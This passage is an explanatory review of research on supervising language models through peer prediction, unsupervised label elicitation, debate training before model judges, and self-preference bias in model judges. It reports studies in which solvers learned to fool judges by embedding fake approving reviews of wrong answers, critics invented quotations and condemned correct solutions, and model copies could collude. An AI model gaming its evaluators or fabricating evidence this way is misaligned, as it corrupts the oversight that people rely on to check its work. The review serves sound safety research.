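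The copies in these tests had not agreed on what to say. Participants that coordinated their lies would predict one another better, so the tests probably understate the danger. The slides propose a large and varied pool of participants to make collusion harder, but describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Copies and shared training data

Copies of one model can earn the same rewards without lying. If four copies make the same mistake and say 20, they earn +1.22 each, as the liars did. A more capable model that joined them and said 24 would score lower, even though 24 is correct. The slides also mention that a participant has no incentive to report something only it knows, because that information will not help predict the others.

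Different models can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Peer prediction might do somewhat better than a vote on such questions, because a misconception scores lower if the expert already expects it. But a rare correct answer would still lose points whenever it made the common wrong answers harder to predict.

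*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates two causes of shared failure in tasks where models infer what their teammates know. Some questions were hard for every model, and copies of the more accurate models also shared mistakes of their own. Mixing different models removed these additional shared mistakes but not the failures on questions that were hard for every model. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve truthfulness on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. These studies examined joint failures and voting, but peer-prediction scores also depend on agreement between models.

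### Payments between different models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has several different models judge whether another model's answers are correct, and rewards the judges based on one another's verdicts. For each pair of judges, a program splits the answers into two halves and counts the four combinations of verdicts in each half. The determinant of each half's counts is the number of answers both judges marked correct times the number both marked incorrect, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The reward is the product of the two determinants.

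With ten answers in each half, two honest judges might agree that four are correct and four are incorrect, and disagree once in each direction. The determinant for each half is then $4\times4-1\times1=15$, and the payment is $15\times15=225$. Judges who always say "correct" earn nothing, because each determinant is $10\times0-0\times0=0$. But if five answers in each half are long and five are short, two judges who grade by length earn $25\times25=625$. A judge who reverses every verdict still earns as much as an honest one, because the reversal changes the sign of both determinants and leaves their product the same.

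The paper proves that honesty does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other judges do. As with the multi-task correction, the proof does not cover grading by length. The learning method keeps each model close to its starting behaviour, which prevents reversal if the model starts out honest. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on general-knowledge and science tests was more than 10% higher than with existing methods, and that models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion.

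*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses different models, but trains them on an answer that combines their responses. The strength of each update depends on how much one response's log-probability changes after a model reads another response, the same quantity Qiu and colleagues use as their score. Accuracy improved on several mathematics benchmarks. The paper leaves tests on held-out questions, larger models and other subjects to future work.

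*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) applies peer prediction to the source documents behind a model-written summary. These documents are more likely than copies of a model to contain separate evidence. The system splits a draft summary into individual claims, finds each source's position on every claim, scores the sources by peer prediction and rewrites the summary without the unreliable sources. The summaries became more accurate and harder to manipulate.

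### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a similar idea within a single model. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a set of examples so that the model can predict each label from all the others. If example $x_i$ has label $y_i$, the method tries to maximise

$$\alpha\sum_i\ln\Pr(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}.$$

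The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "true". The search works as follows:

1. The program gives random labels to eight examples.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the new labels if the total improves, and occasionally keeps them even if it does not, though less often as the search continues.

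Without the rule against contradictions, the method can give every example the same label, such as "true". Each label is then easy to predict from the rest, so the sum comes close to its maximum of zero. The method almost always did this when the researchers removed the rule on a task that asked which of two answers was more helpful and harmless.

These are the accuracies of Llama models, in per cent, using labels from different sources. The first row is for a model with 8 billion parameters and the others are for one with 70 billion:

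| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are correct answers, except in the third row, where they are individual people's choices. People guessed a blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the model already had a skill that its human supervisors lacked.

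Wen and colleagues also used 5,000 labelled pairs to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded this assistant against one trained with production-quality human labels. Their scores matched on average, but the first assistant scored better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

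ICM cannot discover a standard that the model does not already associate with the task. In one test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. According to Anthropic's summary, ICM also cannot handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

Coherence may explain much of why the labels work. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared ICM labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, and the ICM labels did better on all four datasets, by about eight percentage points on two opinion surveys. Coherence makes good labels more useful, but it might also make wrong labels unusually easy to learn. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence is a good guide because a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that produced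 its data. By that argument, a misconception common in the training text can also be coherent.

### Replications and harder tests

One of Wen's co-authors independently reproduced the results with separate code on another Claude model. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, got worse results with the published code, although the original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same. On the task of choosing the better answer, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Accuracy in predicting a blogger's gender rose to about 65% and then slipped to about 60%. Without an answer key, a developer would not have known to stop before accuracy fell.

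Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much of the improvement is possible without searching for mutually predictable labels. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones, probably because the examples made the task clearer. A simple method that reused the model's predictions as new examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. On the misconception test, the original rule against contradictions also leaked information from the answer key, because it forced answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. The 90.9% in the table is therefore not a fully unsupervised result.

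These simple methods worked well with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at that size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested several unsupervised methods on harder data. Instead of ICM, they used the method of reusing predictions, which needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In a test of whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all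 the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. Their confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which had no correct answer, as on mathematics. Combining several unsupervised methods, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

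## Training runs with debate before a model judge

In debate training, one model earns rewards by convincing a judge that its answer is right, while an opponent earns them by convincing the judge that the answer is wrong. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way on mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Opponents can fool the judge too, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the opponent's arguments. In a similar experiment with looser limits, opponents persuaded the judge to reject many correct answers.

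### Two players with opposed rewards

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Two players each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which player gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither player has to defend a position it thinks is false, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

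A debate can be much shorter than the full argument for an answer, because the players pursue only the point they disagree about. Suppose one player gives the wrong number of primes below a million. She must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and either at least one of those is wrong too or they don't add up to her total. Her opponent picks a half with a wrong count, she splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether that number is prime.

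Irving and colleagues generalise this example. If both players are perfect, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge could settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions it can check quickly, if there were a single player.

Their one machine-learning experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each in support of a digit named in advance, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of pictures. It did so on 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The players could choose misleading pixels but not invent them, whereas a language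 model can invent a quotation.

Long arguments are a problem for the theory because a dishonest player may offer one with a flaw that the honest player cannot find, even though both can see that the conclusion is doubtful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rules under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee covers only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those whose answer does not depend on tiny errors in the steps.

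Early experiments with language models mostly hid information from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about a short story that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. Debate made the judge more accurate, but it also gave the judge facts it lacked. In mathematics the judge sees the whole problem, so a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge could have checked on its own.

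### Discussions that aim for agreement

Researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The models are not rewarded for exposing mistakes. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jie Huang and others, which found that this kind of discussion improved reasoning no more than a plain majority vote over the same number of responses. Discussion can also make a wrong majority look stronger. If the sixteen attempts to count the zeros of 100! were revised this way, and the seven in the minority changed to match the nine that gave 20, the wrong answer would become unanimous.

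Another model's opinion can also discourage a model from checking for itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reviewed how judges reached their correct verdicts. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the reviewed cases when it read only the solver's arguments, but in 31% when it also read a critic's. It tended to summarise the critic's arguments instead of testing them. Models in a discussion could easily defer to one another in the same way, although these judges were not trying to reach agreement.

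### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the held-out problems, which resembled AIME contest problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The solver and the critic each reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the solution and a short critique of it. The judge voted eight times on the final answer. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

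About half of each batch trained the model as a solver, and the other half trained it as a critic. The researchers compared this with training the solver alone before the same judge, and with training it on an answer key.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
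| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, closing 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

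They tracked how well the judge was doing with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts all 70 and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.85 and the coefficient is 0.64. If the solver learns to get 28 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, its reward rises to 0.98 and the coefficient drops to 0.22. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

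### What the solver learned without a critic

The solver trained alone began to include reviews of its own work in its solutions, written in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who could find nothing wrong. About 90% of solutions contained such reviews when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

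One of the published examples concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. Any of the first seven letters may still be in the pile, which gives $2^7=128$ combinations. The solver stopped there, having assumed that letter 9 always came next. In fact the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities, so the right answer is

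$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The solution then quoted a critic and a judge who both approved of 128, and called the question an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

Tricks for persuading the judge work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical methods are more specific. Kenton and colleagues think this explains why the reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones when they trained on an answer key, but the gap was smaller when they trained on the judge's verdicts. In this case of shared error, what the solver learned about the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics.

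### What the critic learned

The solver did not start impersonating the judge when it faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Critics learned to make useful objections about steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and these often convinced the judge. They also learned to make useless objections about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won some votes but rarely a majority.

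In one example, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and worked out a lower limit for one of the quantities. The critic noted that no three positive numbers reach that limit, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In another, the solver had correctly solved a logarithm problem. The critic invented a contradiction in the solver's handling of one special case, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

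Most critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution lowered their reward. Critics told only to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Even at 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

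### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reviews to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Critics now mostly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate. Training before that judge then reached almost the same accuracy as training before the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge. The manner of the exchanges did not improve, as solvers wrote their rebuttals in bold type and capital letters and accused the critic of dishonesty.

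Besides the pairwise comparisons and step-by-step formats described earlier, the researchers tried allowing draws and using a fixed outside model as the critic. Neither worked better than training without a critic. They also trained a critic on an answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Either the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

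### Critics that overpowered the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the same experiment. The players were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. In one setup the critic replied once, and in another the solver answered the critique and the critic replied again.

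The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on an answer key. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 updates, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to strongly condemn every solution. It often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then used its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply, to say it was wrong.

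The solver could keep improving before such a judge as long as correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, training still favours the correct ones. The signal is weak, though, and it would disappear if the critic became equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions.

Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed and one set of fairly easy problems, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. When they replaced Llama with a judge as capable as the players, the critic learned the same tactics more slowly, and all the training methods gave similar accuracy. That judge could mark the solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help it very little.

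### Choosing the best of many arguments

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated its effects without training anything. For each question they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a judge score the results. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn solutions. If a solution ranks $k$th from the bottom among $N$, the chance that it wins is

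$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$, the judge's top-rated solution has a 2% chance of selection at $n=1$, 18% at $n=10$ and 33% at $n=20$. Raising $n$ gradually moves the solver towards solutions the judge rates highly. The same calculation can be used separately to strengthen the critic, by selecting the critiques that lower the solver's score most.

The players were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of the published results use Qwen3.6-35B as judge. Without a critic, stronger selection made solutions to programming problems more convincing but less accurate. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the harm on programming and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the solver extra thinking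 time instead produced worse results than debate on programming and puzzles but better results on proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. Gould and colleagues do not conclude that training a critic is pointless, because their sampling method cannot detect small effects and most of the results come from 28 questions. Their players also could not reason privately, so a critic might list and withdraw several supposed flaws before finding a real one, giving the judge reason to distrust it.

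### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train their players either. They used five pairs of models to measure whether a critic helped a judge label solutions correctly. The score in the table, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

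| Players | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
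| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more.

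Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model bad reasoning. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged.

These critics were free to agree with the solver, and no training rewarded them for winning. In comments on the online post *When does debate help a weak judge*, the team agreed with a reader that their form of debate is not adversarial. The experiment therefore shows what a reasonably honest critic can contribute, but provides little evidence about critics trained to win.

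### Why the results differ

The two training experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics dominated the judge until the researchers introduced a word limit. Wells and colleagues saw much the same with critiques of up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. In both experiments, the critic received more reward for successfully attacking a correct solution than for confirming it.

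Easy problems make this worse. Because the rewards add up to 1, a critic facing a perfect judge can get an average reward no higher than the solver's error rate. That is 0.25 if the solver is right 75% of the time and 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. In the second case, the critic can gain much more by misleading the judge than by finding real errors. Kenton and colleagues also think that Wells and colleagues artificially held back their model, which had nearly mastered the problems, by keeping its reasoning short.

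The strength of the judge probably explains most of the disagreement about rebuttals. A judge that can check a critique itself has less need for the solver's reply. Rebuttals made no difference with Kenton and colleagues' normal judge or in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but they helped when the judge could not reason before giving its verdict. The judge in Gould and colleagues' main experiments was similarly weak because it gave its verdict in a single token. The formal proofs are an exception, and the reason remains unclear.

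The findings on whether the critic needs training are harder to reconcile. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did not help, while Gould and colleagues found that it gave nearly all the benefit. Gould and colleagues selected from 50 solutions to each question, which puts a different kind of pressure on the solver than training does. Selection can find a solution that happens to persuade the judge, but it can't build up a habit across thousands of questions, such as writing the judge's review. A solver in training can adapt to a fixed critic just as it adapts to a fixed judge, and a critic that trains alongside it can respond. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of selection and plan to compare their method with full training runs.

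### One model in both roles

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. used the same weights for solver and critic. Irving et al. had recommended this because it keeps the two equally strong. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other could not refute.

Players that share weights cannot increase their combined reward by colluding in a debate, because the judge's votes give them a total of $r+(1-r)=1$ whatever they do. A critic that kept quiet about an error would lose reward to the solver. In a self-resolving market, by contrast, shared weights do invite collusion among copies of a model. Irving and colleagues warned that debate loses this protection if the rules can reward both players at once, for instance by paying a bonus when both seem honest, because the players could then support each other's lies. They also noted that a sufficiently capable model might break into the software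 that runs the debate and make both sides win.

Kenton and colleagues ran something close to a test of collusion. With the weakened judge, they told the solver to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. If both had obeyed throughout, they would have worked together to mislead the judge. But training overrode the solver's instructions, and the solver went back to solving the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. The critic continued to invent errors in the solver's work, and the judge's verdicts were less accurate. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model following a prompt may give up its aim more easily than one that acquired the aim in training.

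Shared mistakes are a more likely problem than deliberate collusion, although critics catch many of their own model's errors. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly grade 76% to 91% of the solutions. The improvement is smaller than it seems, since a critic that approved every solution would already be right 60% to 74% of the time. When both the critic and the judge miss an error, the solver earns the full reward. Giving the critic separate weights might make its mistakes more independent of the solver's, but would double the memory needed.

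Irving and colleagues also worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Two honest players might forget how to expose lies, and lying would then help players win again. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by matching solvers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in the same run. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycles. However, one model had to learn two jobs at once, which made training slower and harder to stabilise.

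### Tasks without an answer key

All of these results come from tasks that a program can grade, unlike open-ended research. In mathematics, a judge that can reason can check whether a critic is bluffing. But a critic can always find something to object to in a research proposal, and the judge may have no calculation to show whether the objection matters. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks.

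Results on mathematics may also understate what debate can do. The judge in the experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so even after a critic found a flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself. A good critic could save the judge more effort on a task where a single serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

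People may also respond to debate differently from the small models that stand in for them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' opinions before and after a debate, to separate the effect of the arguments from what the judges already believed. Debate corrected the mistaken beliefs of human judges but not those of weaker AI models. If this holds more widely, experiments with weak model judges underestimate how much debate would help a person. Such experiments may also miss tactics that would work on a person but not on a model.

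Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before any training, whether the critic is better than the judge at the intended task and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires some examples with known answers. Even without them, a developer can spot one failure if the critic wins almost every exchange, because it has probably learned to fool the judge unless the solver really is almost always wrong. A solver that wins almost every exchange is harder to interpret, since it may have mastered the task or found an argument that neither the critic nor the judge can answer.

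## Measurements of bias and shared error in model judges

Model judges often favour their own answers, though the size of this self-preference depends on the judge, the task and above all the method of measurement. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of replacing one judge with a panel. Self-preference matters most when a judge compares models, as on a leaderboard. When a model grades only its own answers, as in self-rewarding training, favouring them all equally does not change how they rank, but the model still misses errors it cannot recognise.

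### Telling bias from quality

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a competitor's. A good model will do this often without being biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's verdicts with gold judgments, which in this case were the combined verdicts of three other models. These are the results for four judges whose answers competed with those of Llama 3.1 70B on 500 general requests:

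| Judge | Judge preferred its own answer | Gold panel preferred that answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B chose its own answers most often, but the panel chose them almost as often. The DeepSeek model was the most biased of the four, although it chose its own answers only slightly more than half the time. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers slightly less often than the panel did, so it was slightly biased against itself. Comparing it only with Llama would suggest the opposite, because Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time and Qwen chose them 52.3% of the time. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 questions, the difference between their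 rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Comparing a model's verdicts with gold judgments can also mislead when the model is an incompetent judge. Suppose a model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it picks winners at random. It will pick its own answers 50% of the time, and the method will report a bias of 42 points. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, their smallest model, and concluded that small models are more biased than large ones.

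Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reanalysed those data with a better control. Using only questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one, they compared its probability of voting for that answer with its probability of voting for another model's losing answer to the same question. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, both probabilities were about 50%, so it was guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-32B is more biased on this evidence. Its probability of voting for a losing answer was 22% when the answer was its own and 10% when it was another model's, leaving a bias of 12 points.

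Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, but results varied widely by model and task. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for one it hadn't written. GPT-4 showed the opposite preference on news summaries, by about 20 points.

Another design keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank the same answer fourth on average, its bias is two positions. Differences in quality between answers cancel out because every judge is ranking the same one. But the method treats the other judges as the standard, so a judge that sees a merit in its own answer that the others miss will appear biased.

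A statistical model with human scores avoids relying on other models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three people score each of 5,364 answers from nine models, then fitted an equation of roughly this form for each judge $j$:

$$\text{judge's score}=\delta_j+\beta_j\times\text{human score}+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_j\,[\text{same family}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise. The constant $\delta_j$ measures the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ how closely its scores follow people's scores, $\gamma_j$ its self-preference and $\lambda_j$ its preference for other models from the same company. With $\delta_j=0$, $\beta_j=0.8$ and $\gamma_j=0.25$, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. A difference in taste can show up as self-preference in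 this equation, for example if the judge scores a certain style higher than people do and also writes in that style. Adding answer length to the equation hardly changed the estimates.

### Size and direction of the bias

The most recent results come from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

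| Judge | Self-preference, in positions | Comparisons its own answer won in its own ranking | Average rank from all eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
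| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

The two Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the others ranked them. Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.97 is close to the highest possible, because the other judges already placed its answers about second and it could raise them by only about one position. Its bias might have been larger if its answers had been worse.

Removing the grading criteria barely changed the average, which was 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. The average was lower in conversations with simulated patients, at 0.53 to 0.62. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' judgments, so some of the judges that differed from the rest may have been correct.

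Other studies found bias both for and against the judge's own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers that two separate models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer whichever was shown first in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Seven of the judges often failed to recognise even a clearly better answer. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers, five favoured the other model's, and two showed no clear bias.

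The baseline is how often the judge consistently picks a given answer when other models wrote both. It can't remove preferences for length and style, though Yang and colleagues meant it to do this as well. Either answer in a pair can be the given one, so the baseline averages half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that always preferred the longer answer, and always wrote the longer one, would have a measured self-preference of 50 points.

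Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-preference in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

### Why judges favour their own answers

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and others found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the study's summarisation experiments with their control, the self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 disappeared. The correlation between recognition and preference may therefore have little to do with how these models treat their own work.

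Being told who wrote something affects judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, 30 times over. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the selector 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet with no label attached, average self-preference was only 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Individual judges varied, with some favouring their own selections and others favouring those of their peers.

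The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections with the first label 0.43 points higher than those with the second, regardless of who had made them. Similar labels shifted scores for research proposals by 0.2 points out of ten overall, although proposals labelled as the judge's own scored slightly lower for feasibility.

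By contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The difference may arise because a judge can use a name to favour itself only if it knows which model it is, whereas the words "your own" identify its answer directly.

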